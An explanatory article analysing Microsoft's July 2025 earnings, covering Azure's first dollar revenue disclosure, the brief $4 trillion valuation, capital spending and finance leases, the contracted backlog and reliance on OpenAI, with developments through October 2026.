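# Microsoft's July 2025 earnings report: Azure revenue, capital spending and the shortage of data centre capacity

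## What Microsoft reported on 30 July 2025 and how investors reacted

Microsoft sells software such as Windows and Office, owns LinkedIn and Xbox, and rents out computing power under the name Azure. On 30 July 2025 it published its results for April to June, the last quarter of its accounting year. Within a day its stock market value had passed $4 trillion, which only the chipmaker Nvidia had done before.

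### Azure and why AI developers rent it

Azure is a set of services that customers use over a network from Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists computing, storage, networking and AI among them, and customers pay mainly for what they use. They do not have to buy or house servers, or employ people to run them. On the earnings call with analysts, chief executive Satya Nadella said that setting up servers takes expertise, capital and time, whereas a cloud customer can add capacity for a burst of work and drop it afterwards (Microsoft, 2025).

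AI developers have more reason than most companies to rent computing capacity. Training a large model, or answering millions of users with it, takes many GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems), and few young companies could also pay for the buildings and power connections. AI systems need ordinary computing and storage too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps its users' chat histories and profiles in an Azure database, so every ChatGPT conversation uses Azure for storage as well as for the model. Other customers don't train models, but pay to run those of OpenAI, Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek through an Azure service called Foundry.

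### The fiscal calendar and some terms

Microsoft's fiscal year begins on 1 July and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal year 2025 (FY25) ran from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, and the quarter from July to September 2025 was the first of FY26. When executives referred in July 2025 to the first half of the fiscal year, they meant July to December 2025.

Guidance is a company's own forecast for a coming quarter or year. Microsoft keeps it out of the press release, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, gives it on the earnings call. For July to September 2025, Hood gave a revenue range for each of the company's three divisions, and the ranges add up to between $74.7 billion and $75.8 billion. That is slightly less than the revenue Microsoft had just reported for April to June, its largest quarter of the year. Growth rates here therefore compare a quarter with the same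 quarter a year earlier.

Growth in constant currency excludes the effect of exchange rates. To calculate it, Microsoft converts its sales in euros, yen and other foreign currencies into dollars at the previous year's average rates. In the June 2025 quarter, exchange rates added about $0.6 billion to revenue, which grew 18%, or 17% in constant currency.

A run rate is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Microsoft's run rate for the June quarter was about $306 billion, while its revenue for the full year was $281.7 billion. A growing business normally has a run rate above its annual revenue, and the seasonally strong June quarter widens the gap here. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue is therefore misleading.

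### The results

These are the headline figures from the press release that Microsoft (2025) issued on 30 July. Growth in constant currency stands in brackets.

| | April–June 2025 | Growth on a year earlier | Fiscal year 2025 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $76.4 billion | 18% (17%) | $281.7 billion | 15% (15%) |
| Operating income | $34.3 billion | 23% (22%) | $128.5 billion | 17% (18%) |
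| Net income | $27.2 billion | 24% (22%) | $101.8 billion | 16% (15%) |
| Diluted earnings per share | $3.65 | 24% (22%) | $13.64 | 16% (16%) |

Some news reports confused operating income with net income. Fox Business' *Microsoft joins exclusive $4T market cap club after AI surge* (2025), for instance, gives $34.3 billion as net income. That figure is operating income, which is revenue less the costs of running the business. Subtracting $1.7 billion of other expense, mostly losses on companies in which Microsoft holds a stake, and then tax at roughly 17% leaves net income of $27.2 billion, or $3.65 per share.

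Revenue grew in all three divisions. Productivity and Business Processes, which includes Microsoft 365 (the subscription version of Office) and LinkedIn, brought in $33.1 billion, up 16%. Intelligent Cloud, which includes Azure and server software that customers run on their own premises, brought in $29.9 billion and grew fastest, at 26%. More Personal Computing, which includes Windows, Xbox and search advertising, rose 9% to $13.5 billion.

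Microsoft disclosed Azure's annual revenue in dollars for the first time, reporting more than $75 billion for FY25. Hood forecast more than $30 billion of capital expenditures, which are spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and servers, for the next quarter. She also said that demand for Azure still exceeded supply and that she expected the shortage to last through December 2025.

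### The first $4 trillion

Microsoft released the results after the stock market closed. Earnings were $3.65 a share, about 8% above the $3.37 analysts had expected. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Microsoft climbs to $4 trillion in after-hours trading on blowout earnings* that the shares rose by more than 7% after hours, taking Microsoft's value past $4 trillion.

A company's market value is its share price times the number of its shares. Microsoft had 7,433,166,379 shares outstanding on 24 July 2025, by the count in its annual report, so it is worth $4 trillion when one share costs:

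$4,000,000,000,000 ÷ 7,433,166,379 ≈ $538.13

On the morning of 31 July the shares stood at $546.33, up 6.6%, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). At that price the company was worth about $4.06 trillion. Nvidia had passed $4 trillion three weeks earlier, on 9 July. The figures imply that Microsoft's shares had closed at about $512.50 the day before, so the company would be worth $4 trillion only while its shares were up at least 5% from that close.

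Microsoft's market value passed $4 trillion on 31 July 2025, but the shares closed roughly $5 below the price needed to keep it there. GeekWire described the value that morning as moving above and below $4 trillion from one moment to the next. Shortly after midday the shares' gain had narrowed to 4.3% and the value was slightly under $4 trillion, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft becomes 2nd company to hit $4 trillion valuation* (2025). The shares ended the day up 3.9%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Losses for health care stocks help push Wall Street lower* (2025), and *Microsoft briefly becomes the second company to hit $4 trillion* (Kopack, 2025) put the closing value at $3.97 trillion.

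Analysts gave most of the credit to Azure, and more to its quarterly growth than to its new annual total. Azure's revenue for the quarter was up 39% on a year earlier (the 34% also reported is growth for the full year). GeekWire reported that Jason Ader of the investment bank William Blair wrote to clients that the 39% had "crushed expectations". Angelo Zino of CFRA Research pointed to the same number in the Daily Sabah story and attributed nearly all of the recent rise in Microsoft's valuation to AI. That may overstate AI's role in this quarter, since Hood told analysts that revenue from Azure's AI services had come in about as expected.

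Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS also pointed to Microsoft's "very strong cost control". Operating expenses grew 6% while revenue grew 18%, and the number of employees stayed at about 228,000. Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs told Hood on the call that he took the spending forecast as a good sign for the orders Microsoft had in hand. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush wrote of "eye-popping cloud and AI strength" and raised his target for the share price from $600 to $625, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Can't Hold Meta, Microsoft Gains*.

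Nobody can determine how much each of these causes contributed to the one-day rise of 3.9%, and analysts who already recommend a share tend to be less critical of it. The general market does not explain the rise, since the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.4% that day.

### The valuation from October 2025 to October 2026

Microsoft's market value closed above $4 trillion on 28 October 2025, reaching $4.04 trillion at $542.07 a share, Newsday reported. The rise followed a deal with OpenAI rather than an earnings report. OpenAI had reorganised as a more conventional for-profit company, leaving Microsoft with a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

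Investors did not share Rangan's optimism about the spending for long. The next quarterly results came soon after the October record and showed capital expenditures well above analysts' expectations. *惨痛重挫→再创新高，微软股东近3个月体验“从地狱到天堂”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, dates the change of mood to that report, when investors began to ask how much Microsoft would have to spend before AI became profitable. On 29 January 2026, after another set of results, the shares fell by about 10% in a day. Azure had again grown 39%, the rate that had delighted analysts in July, but investors now focused on the cost of data centres and on Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the business that customers had signed for but Microsoft had not yet booked as revenue.

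Investors also worried that AI would shrink the market for ordinary business software, which is still a large part of what Microsoft sells. In June 2026 the shares lost 17%, their worst month since 2000, according to Bloomberg figures cited in InternetUA's *Акції Microsoft оновили історичний максимум і додали $1,4 трлн капіталізації* (2026). On 25 June they fell below $350, a price that values the company at about $2.6 trillion.

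Microsoft's shares had recovered a little by 29 July 2026, when they closed at $390.54. At that price, the company was worth about $2.9 trillion, based on the 7,425,545,491 shares reported in its *Form 10-K* (2026). The price was 28% below the record close of October 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft's stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008*, puts the fall at nearly 30%, measured from a high of $555.

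That evening Microsoft reported its results for FY26. Azure had grown 43% in the final quarter, above guidance of 39% to 40%, and Hood forecast 45% growth for the next quarter. The shares rose 15% the following day, adding about $450 billion to the company's value. No company had ever gained so much value in a day, according to ABC News' *Why is Microsoft stock soaring?* (2026). The gain still left Microsoft worth around $3.4 trillion.

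The shares did not fully recover until 13 October 2026, when they reached $543.45, their first record in almost a year, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft's wild ride* for GeekWire. Microsoft's value was again just above $4 trillion, up about $1.4 trillion since late June.

Anyone who had bought at the close on 31 July 2025 was then only about 2% ahead, excluding dividends, although profit had grown much faster. Net income for FY26 rose 31% to $133.7 billion, according to *微软第四财季净利润同比增长31%，Azure年收入首超1000亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Investors were paying about $39 for each dollar of Microsoft's latest annual profit in July 2025 and about $30 at the October 2026 record. By that measure, the second $4 trillion valuation depended less on expected future profits than the first.

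Microsoft's market value fell back below that level within two weeks. During trading on 26 October it was about $3.898 trillion, third in the world and just ahead of Google's parent company, according to *微软市值重回全球第三 谷歌A股退居第四* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Two days later Microsoft reported revenue of $92.3 billion for July to September 2026, up 19%, and its shares rose 2.9% after hours (陆, *微软最新财报出炉*, 2026).

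## What the $75 billion Azure figure counts and what drove it

For years Microsoft published Azure's growth rate but not its revenue. Microsoft's *Intelligent Cloud*, a page from its FY23 results, is typical. It gives 29% growth for "Azure and other cloud services" but no dollar amount, so nobody outside the company could calculate revenue from the percentage. Amazon and Google published revenue for their cloud businesses, while Microsoft combined Azure with Windows Server, SQL Server and enterprise services in one total, as SiliconANGLE (2023) pointed out.

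An internal Azure revenue figure became public in 2023 through a badly redacted document on a court website, during the US Federal Trade Commission's court case to stop Microsoft from buying the games publisher Activision. The Information reported that the document showed expected Azure revenue of $34 billion for FY22. That was about half of Amazon's cloud revenue, according to CRN's *2022 Microsoft Azure Revenue Less Than Estimated, Half That Of AWS*. theCUBE Research wrote that most analysts, itself included, had overestimated Azure revenue by more than $10 billion.

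The $34 billion was a forecast that Nadella gave the board in June 2022. It covered "the cloud server business within Azure", according to The Information, as quoted by Slashdot, so it may leave out some of what Microsoft later counted. Still, it fits the 2025 disclosure fairly well. Revenue would have had to grow about 28% a year to go from $34 billion in FY22 to the roughly $56 billion that the new figure implies for FY24, which is close to the 29% growth Microsoft reported for FY23.

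### What counted as Azure

The "other cloud services" in the name were a small addition to the computing, storage and AI that Azure rents out. They included GitHub (where programmers store and share code), other developer tools, Security Copilot (an AI assistant for security staff) and cloud software for healthcare. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) identifies these products because Microsoft took them out of Azure in September 2026. Without them, Azure's revenue for FY25 was $72.6 billion, so they brought in at least $2.4 billion, or about 3% of the total.

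In August 2024, at the start of FY25, Microsoft changed its reporting to bring the commercial parts of Microsoft 365 together in one division. Subscriptions such as Enterprise Mobility + Security, which companies buy per employee to manage devices and log-ins, now count there instead of in Azure. Growth rates from before the change are therefore not strictly comparable with Azure's 34% growth in FY25.

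The $75 billion excludes several of Microsoft's best-known AI products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Excel, belongs to Productivity and Business Processes. Microsoft listed the consumer Copilot app with Bing, under search advertising. GitHub Copilot, which writes code, did count towards Azure until the 2026 change moved it to Microsoft 365. Azure revenue is therefore a poor measure of Microsoft's AI revenue, because it includes a great deal of ordinary computing and leaves out much of the company's AI sales.

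### The arithmetic, and the comparison with Amazon and Google

Two further figures follow from the $75 billion and its growth of 34%:

Azure revenue in FY24: $75 billion ÷ 1.34 ≈ $56 billion

Azure's share of company revenue in FY25: $75 billion ÷ $281.7 billion ≈ 27%

Azure's revenue therefore grew by about $19 billion that year, about half of Microsoft's $36.6 billion increase, though Azure made up roughly a quarter of the company's revenue.

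Constellation Research's *Microsoft delivers strong Q4, Azure delivers $75 billion in annual revenue* compared Azure's total with run rates of $116 billion for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and $50 billion for Google Cloud. The comparison understates Azure's relative size because its $75 billion includes July to September 2024, when the business was much smaller, while the run rates are based only on the latest quarter.

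Microsoft's quarterly figures, published in September 2026, allow a fairer comparison. On the narrower definition, Azure brought in $16.0 billion in the first quarter of FY25 and $20.7 billion in the last. Four times the last quarter is about $83 billion, which makes Azure about 71% of the size of AWS, rather than the 65% that the $75 billion total suggests. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud stay in the same order. The comparison with Google has another flaw, because Google Cloud's revenue includes Workspace, its competitor to Microsoft 365.

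### Why Azure grew 39% in the quarter

Azure's growth rose from 33% in January to March 2025 to 39% in April to June. On the July call, Hood said the result was well ahead of expectations because of faster growth in "our core infrastructure business primarily from our largest customers". Revenue from AI services was roughly what Microsoft had expected.

Hood was explaining why the result beat the forecast, so her comment doesn't show that AI had little to do with the growth. If Microsoft had forecast AI services correctly, they could have supplied half of Azure's growth without causing any of the growth above the forecast.

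Karl Keirstead of UBS asked why growth had been unexpectedly high for a second consecutive quarter, and Nadella named three causes. The first was companies moving existing systems from their own servers to Azure. Nestlé, for instance, had moved more than 10,000 servers and over 200 installations of the business software SAP. Nadella thought such migrations were "at best, maybe in the middle innings". The second was growth among customers whose applications had always run in the cloud, such as online retailers. Some of them had first come to Azure for AI and then brought other work. The third was new AI applications. Nadella did not say how much each cause contributed.

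Microsoft used to publish how much AI services contributed to Azure's growth. For July to September 2024, the *Intelligent Cloud* page attributed 12 of Azure's 33 percentage points of growth to them. For January to March 2025, Microsoft attributed 16 of 33 points to them, almost half. The contribution from everything else fell from 21 points to 17 between those quarters.

In July 2025, Microsoft began publishing Azure's revenue in dollars but stopped publishing how much of Azure's growth came from AI. Neither the press release nor the call gave AI's share. The annual report also left it out, attributing the year's growth to "demand for our portfolio of services". The following quarter's *Intelligent Cloud* page didn't give it either.

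The old series allows a rough estimate. If AI services again contributed about 16 points of growth in April to June 2025, the rest of Azure contributed about 23, up from 17 a quarter earlier. That would agree with Hood's account. But Microsoft may have expected AI's contribution to rise, in which case "in line" would mean more than 16 points, and growth in the rest of Azure would have accelerated less.

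The published shares probably understated AI's effect, because revenue from the ordinary servers and databases that AI companies rent may not be counted under AI services. ChatGPT, for example, depends on one database for its chat histories and another, PostgreSQL, for the metadata that keeps the service running. Nadella said that every GPU needs storage and conventional computing alongside it, and that Microsoft tracks the ratio. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley remarked on the same call that AI start-ups had become some of Microsoft's biggest customers. Hood did not name the "largest customers" behind the quarter's surprise, so some of the growth in core infrastructure may also have come from AI companies.

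AI can also bring in ordinary cloud revenue. If a retailer comes to Azure to try an AI model and later moves its online shop there, what it pays to host the shop is ordinary cloud revenue that Microsoft might not have won without AI. There is therefore no clear way to count such a customer when dividing revenue into AI and non-AI.

### Token and user counts as evidence of demand

Nadella gave several measures of use instead of AI revenue. The most informative was the number of tokens that customers processed through Foundry, the Azure service for running AI models. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. Foundry processed more than 500 trillion tokens in FY25, an average of about 16 million a second and over seven times as many as the year before.

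Nadella called the count a sign of wide adoption "beyond a few head apps and services", meaning the very large AI products. It covers only requests sent through Foundry's programming interfaces, so it excludes model training and may exclude Microsoft's own products. It is still good evidence that other businesses were building AI into their software.

The token count is much weaker evidence about revenue, because prices differ greatly between models and Microsoft did not publish the average. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, 500 trillion tokens would bring in $500 million. At $10, they would bring in $5 billion, about a quarter of the revenue Azure added that year. A sevenfold rise in tokens also doesn't require seven times as many processors. Nadella said that software improvements alone had let each GPU produce 90% more tokens from the GPT-4o family of models than a year earlier.

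By October 2026 Microsoft was reporting Foundry's revenue growth. Revenue had more than tripled in a year, and Hood attributed part of the quarter's better-than-expected result to higher revenue per token, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Revenue can therefore grow faster or slower than token volume, depending on the price of the models customers choose.

The user counts are less closely tied to Azure's revenue. More than 100 million people a month used an app in the Copilot family, at work or at home. Someone who opened one once may count the same as someone who used it all day, and the total does not separate paying users from those on a free version. Microsoft did not say in July 2025 how many Microsoft 365 Copilot subscriptions it had sold. A year later, Microsoft (2026) told analysts on its July call that it had more than 30 million paid seats, which is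 a far better guide to what companies will pay for.

The largest count, 800 million monthly users, included anyone who used an AI feature in any Microsoft product. Nadella did not list the features. Many of these people presumably already used the product and came across AI in it, so the figure measures how many people Microsoft can reach but not whether they would pay. The 800 million probably include most of the 100 million Copilot users, so adding the two figures would count people twice.

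Neither count measures how much computing capacity Copilot uses. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a document, the request takes up some of that capacity, but the subscription revenue goes to another part of the company. Rapid growth in Copilot use can therefore increase Microsoft's need for data centres without adding to Azure's sales.

### Azure's revenue after July 2025

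Hood forecast that Azure would grow about 37% in constant currency in July to September 2025, down from 39% the quarter before. Microsoft then reported 39% again, or 40% before adjusting for exchange rates. Growth stayed at 38% or 39% in constant currency for the next two quarters and rose to 43% in April to June 2026. These rates reflect supply as well as demand, because throughout the year Microsoft had more orders than it could fill.

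Nadella announced Azure revenue of more than $100 billion for FY26, up 41%. Growth of 41% on at least $75 billion gives roughly $106 billion, so the round number was conservative.

In September 2026 Microsoft adopted the narrower definition of Azure and published revenue on that basis for each quarter since July 2024. Nadella described the new Azure as "more purely our consumption-based platform and infrastructure business". The change lowered Azure's FY26 revenue to $101.9 billion and its growth to 40%. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*, calculated that Azure made up close to 33% of Microsoft's revenue in the June quarter.

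Microsoft first included a quarterly Azure figure in an earnings report on 28 October. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Azure brought in $33.2 billion in July to September 2026, up 48% from a year earlier. Dividing by 1.48 gives $22.4 billion for the same quarter of 2025, which agrees with the $22,384 million that Microsoft had published in September.

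| Quarter | Azure revenue, narrower definition | Growth on a year earlier (constant currency) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $22.4 billion | 40% (39%) |
| October–December 2025 | $24.1 billion | 39% (38%) |
| January–March 2026 | $26.0 billion | 40% (39%) |
| April–June 2026 | $29.4 billion | 42% (42%) |
| July–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 48% (48%) |

None of these amounts is directly comparable with the $75 billion reported in July 2025, which uses the wider definition. The comparable figure for FY25 is $72.6 billion. Azure's revenue in July to September 2026 was almost half that amount.

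Azure's quarterly revenue rose by less than $2 billion each quarter until March 2026, and then by $3.4 billion and $3.8 billion. The reasons for the growth also changed. In July 2025 AI services had only met expectations, but in October 2026 Hood credited the better-than-expected result to Foundry and to engineers who had found unused capacity on conventional processors. She forecast growth of 49% to 50% for the next quarter.

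This demand is more secure if it is spread across many customers. On the July 2026 call Hood said that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud revenue in FY26 came from customers other than frontier model companies, the firms such as OpenAI that build the most advanced AI models. But Microsoft Cloud revenue was more than $214 billion, over twice Azure's, and includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions that have little to do with those firms. Frontier model companies therefore contributed well over $20 billion. If most of that was for computing, they accounted for more than a fifth of Azure's revenue.

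OpenAI's payments point to a similar share. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reported that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in FY26, including a portion of OpenAI's own sales. An analysis covered in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put that at around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The payments equal at most about 24% of Azure's revenue, since Microsoft may not count all of them as Azure sales. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) concluded that outsiders cannot calculate OpenAI's exact contribution from the published numbers.

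Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI has grown since. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in July to September 2026, about 11% of the company's revenue. The quarterly average in FY26 was $6 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at most 30% of Azure's revenue in the latest quarter. Asked about the mix of customers on the October call, Nadella said that selling a lot of capacity to four customers might produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business as far as I'm concerned".

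## What the $30 billion spending forecast covered and what was spent

Microsoft's capital expenditures, or capex, are larger than the cash it pays for buildings and equipment. For April to June 2025, Microsoft reported capex of $24.2 billion but paid out only $17.1 billion. Most of the difference came from finance leases. These are rental contracts so close to a purchase that the accounts treat them as one. Microsoft adds the full value of such a lease to capex when the lease begins, although it will pay the rent over many years. That quarter, finance leases came to $6.5 billion:

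$24.2 billion − $6.5 billion − $17.1 billion = $0.6 billion

The last $0.6 billion is a matter of timing, mainly goods that had arrived before Microsoft paid for them.

More than half of the $24.2 billion went on long-lived assets, meaning sites and buildings that Microsoft expects to bring in revenue for 15 years or more. Most of the rest went on servers containing GPUs and CPUs (conventional processors).

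### The forecast and the outcome

Hood forecast capex of more than $30 billion for July to September 2025, at least 24% above the quarter she had just reported and at least 50% above the $20 billion recorded a year earlier. She cited strong demand, but warned that the total could change with the timing of finance leases. Some large leased sites were due in the first half of the fiscal year. If a landlord hands over a data centre on 1 October instead of 30 September, its whole value moves into the next quarter.

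Microsoft (2025) told analysts on 29 October that capital spending had been $34.9 billion, compared with the $30 billion forecast. Finance leases, mostly for large data centre sites, made up $11.1 billion of the total, and cash payments made up $19.4 billion. The remaining $4.4 billion reflects differences between when spending was recorded and when it was paid.

| | April–June 2025 | July–September 2025 | Change |
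|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $17.1 billion | $19.4 billion | +$2.3 billion |
| Finance leases | $6.5 billion | $11.1 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Timing of payments | $0.6 billion | $4.4 billion | +$3.8 billion |
| Capex | $24.2 billion | $34.9 billion | +$10.7 billion |

Capex therefore rose by $10.7 billion in one quarter, while the cash paid rose by only $2.3 billion.

This is why free cash flow barely moved, rising from $25.6 billion the quarter before to $25.7 billion. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations less the cash it pays for property and equipment. Microsoft's operations brought in $45.1 billion, up $2.5 billion, which covered the extra payments. Hood attributed the small effect on free cash flow to finance leases, but goods received and not yet paid for mattered almost as much.

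Cash payments moved closer to capex in October to December 2025, rising by $10.5 billion to $29.9 billion while capex rose by just $2.6 billion to $37.5 billion, according to Microsoft. Operations also brought in less cash than in the previous quarter, and free cash flow fell to $5.9 billion.

### The contracted backlog as justification

On the July 2025 call, Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs asked how capital spending would compare with Azure's growth in the years ahead. Hood pointed first to the $368 billion contracted backlog, which is business that customers had signed for but Microsoft had not yet recorded as revenue. She said she felt "very good" about the return on the spending because it was tied to contracts already signed.

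The backlog had grown 37% in a year. Microsoft expected to record about 35% of it, roughly $129 billion, as revenue within 12 months and the remaining $239 billion later. The part due within 12 months had grown 21% and the later part 49%, so customers were committing further ahead. Bookings, the value of contracts signed during a period, had passed $100 billion in a quarter for the first time.

This is good evidence that Microsoft was not building purely on speculation. But the $368 billion covers all of Microsoft Cloud, including Microsoft 365 subscriptions, which probably need much less computing capacity per dollar of revenue than GPU rentals. The revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and other operating costs, so $129 billion of revenue isn't enough to cover $129 billion of capital spending.

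Hood linked the contract backlog most closely to servers and other short-lived equipment. More than half of the June quarter's capital spending was for assets meant to last at least 15 years, far longer than most of the contracts, so Microsoft was relying on customers it had not yet signed to pay for the buildings.

Rangan also asked when revenue growth would catch up with capex growth. Hood said she was not trying to pick a date. She said companies that pick one during an expansion usually choose one that is too conservative and lose market share.

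### Overbuilding and the length of contracts

In October 2025 Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked whether there was a bubble, which he said was the question he heard most from investors. He wanted to know what Hood would watch to make sure Microsoft was not building too much.

Hood answered that servers last roughly as long as the contracts they serve. Microsoft buys processors for business it has already booked, and the backlog, by then $392 billion, had an average duration of about two years, so customers would use most of it fairly soon. She said the company had been short of space and power for several years, and that the buildings that supply them last 15 to 20 years. Her confidence that Microsoft would need all of those buildings was "very high". No contract guarantees that need in the later years, though a building can house several generations of servers and is therefore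 less likely than they are to become obsolete.

Moerdler asked about the servers again in January 2026. Microsoft spreads their cost over six years, but the average duration of its backlog was only two and a half, so he asked who would pay for the remaining years. Hood replied that the average combines fairly short Microsoft 365 contracts with longer Azure ones. She said many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and those for some of its largest customers were under contract for all of it.

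The two answers are slightly inconsistent, because Microsoft pointed to short contracts as reassurance in October and to long ones in January. The January answer better addresses the risk that a GPU will sit idle after its first contract ends. But a six-year contract protects Microsoft only if the customer can pay for all six years, and the customers who want that many GPUs are probably AI companies whose revenue is uncertain.

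On Microsoft's earnings call in April 2026, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked who was "paying for all this", since his bank's surveys of company technology chiefs showed no increase in expected IT spending overall. Microsoft said on the call that its AI revenue had reached an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. Its capital spending that quarter was $31.9 billion, or about $128 billion a year at the same rate. The comparison is harsh, because data centres earn revenue for years and some of the spending was for non-AI computing. Still, AI revenue would have to keep growing very quickly to justify the spending.

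### Reliance on a few AI companies

Weiss had raised a different worry in July 2025, that AI start-ups might build their own infrastructure as they grew or become Microsoft's competitors. Nadella replied that every new computing platform begins with a few very large applications. He said Microsoft learns from running them, and other customers then use what it has built. He said he wished Netflix had run on Azure in the early days.

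By October the contracts had become much larger. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan said that some AI companies were signing commitments worth 20 times their current revenue, and asked how Microsoft judged whether they could pay. Nadella and Hood mainly argued that the capacity is "fungible", meaning that the same data centres can train models, answer users' requests, host a retailer's database or run Microsoft's own Copilot products. Hood added that Microsoft installs the processors and storage only when a contract starts, which gives it time to check on the customer. She also said that Microsoft considers customers' ability to meet their commitments when it calculates the backlog.

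Microsoft had also turned down some business. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes Nadella as saying that each time the company refused a deal, "the day after, I feel better". He wanted to keep capacity for a wider range of customers and for Microsoft's own research.

Being able to reuse capacity protects Microsoft well if one customer fails while others are waiting. Azure was short of capacity, so Microsoft could probably have found new users for OpenAI's servers, although perhaps not at the same price. Reuse offers much less protection against a general fall in demand for AI, because many customers would cut back at once, leaving far more GPUs than non-AI work, such as running a retailer's database, could use.

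### OpenAI's $250 billion and the backlog after it

On 28 October 2025, the day before the quarterly results, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement in which OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The $392 billion backlog at the end of September did not include this commitment. By the end of December the backlog had reached $625 billion, partly because of the OpenAI agreement and a commitment from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

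| End of | Contracted backlog | Growth on a year earlier | Growth without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $368 billion | 37% | not given |
| September 2025 | $392 billion | 51% | not given |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | 28% |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% |

OpenAI's share in December, about 45%, was roughly $281 billion. Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies told Hood in January that everyone was concerned about the exposure. Hood said she would have focused instead on the other 55%, roughly $350 billion, which came from customers across many products, industries and countries and had grown 28%. She called OpenAI a great partnership and said she felt good about it, but that doesn't explain how OpenAI would pay.

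The 55% was also less diverse than it sounds, because it included Anthropic. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

In July 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of $678 billion, up 84% from a year earlier, or 25% excluding OpenAI. OpenAI must have accounted for at least $218 billion of the backlog, or about a third, because even if none of the previous year's $368 billion had come from OpenAI, growth of 25% would have brought the other customers' total to only $460 billion.

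They also weaken Hood's argument that capex followed the backlog. Capex in the June 2026 quarter was 69% higher than a year earlier, in line with growth in the total backlog but far above the 25% growth in the backlog excluding OpenAI. The latest quarter's figures were better, since all of the backlog's increase between March and June came from customers other than frontier model companies. Microsoft also expected to record about 30% of the backlog as revenue within 12 months, up from 25% in March.

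The backlog then stopped growing, as Microsoft signed new business only about as fast as it delivered existing orders. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives a backlog of $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% from a year earlier but down $1 billion from June. Bookings fell 12%, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), mainly because the year-earlier figure included a very large Azure order.

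### The full-year forecast

In July 2025 Hood said that capital spending would grow by a smaller percentage in FY26 than it had in FY25. Three months later she said that the FY26 growth rate would instead be higher than FY25's. Demand and the backlog were growing faster than expected, and Microsoft was buying more GPUs and CPUs.

| Quarter | Capex | Of which finance leases | Cash paid | Free cash flow |
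|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | $11.1 billion | $19.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $29.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $35.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| FY26 | $145.3 billion | $28.1 billion | $116.0 billion | $67.0 billion |

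Capital spending totalled $145.3 billion in FY26, up from about $88 billion in FY25 and $56 billion in FY24. It grew by roughly 58% in FY25 and 65% in FY26, which matched the October forecast rather than the July one.

However, the July forecast was not far off. If capex had grown at the same rate as in FY25, it would have reached about $140 billion, roughly $5 billion less than Microsoft actually spent. Much of that difference came from higher prices, which raised spending without adding capacity. In April 2026 Hood expected more expensive components, such as memory chips, to add about $5 billion to capex in the June quarter alone.

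Over the full year, the timing differences nearly cancelled out. Capital spending excluding finance leases was $117.2 billion, only $1.2 billion more than Microsoft paid in cash. Annual figures are a better guide to its spending than any single quarter.

### The lease change and the forecasts for 2026

From 1 July 2026, Microsoft assumes that its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15. Hood said the new figure reflected the company's experience with its buildings. Spreading the buildings' cost over more years lowers the annual charge against profit. Hood expected little benefit to operating income in FY27, but the change has a much larger effect on capex.

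The reason is how accountants classify leases. Under US rules, a lease normally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease on a new data centre covers the building's whole life if that life is 15 years, but only 60% of it if the life is 25 years. At 60%, the lease is an operating lease unless it meets one of the other tests for a finance lease. Operating leases are treated as rent and left out of capex, even though Microsoft uses the same building and owes the same money. A 20-year lease covers 80% of the 25-year life and would still count as a finance lease, so some leases stay in capex.

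In April 2026 Hood forecast capex of roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. In July she lowered the figure to about $175 billion and attributed the whole reduction to the lease change. Microsoft's plans were otherwise the same, so it was not building less.

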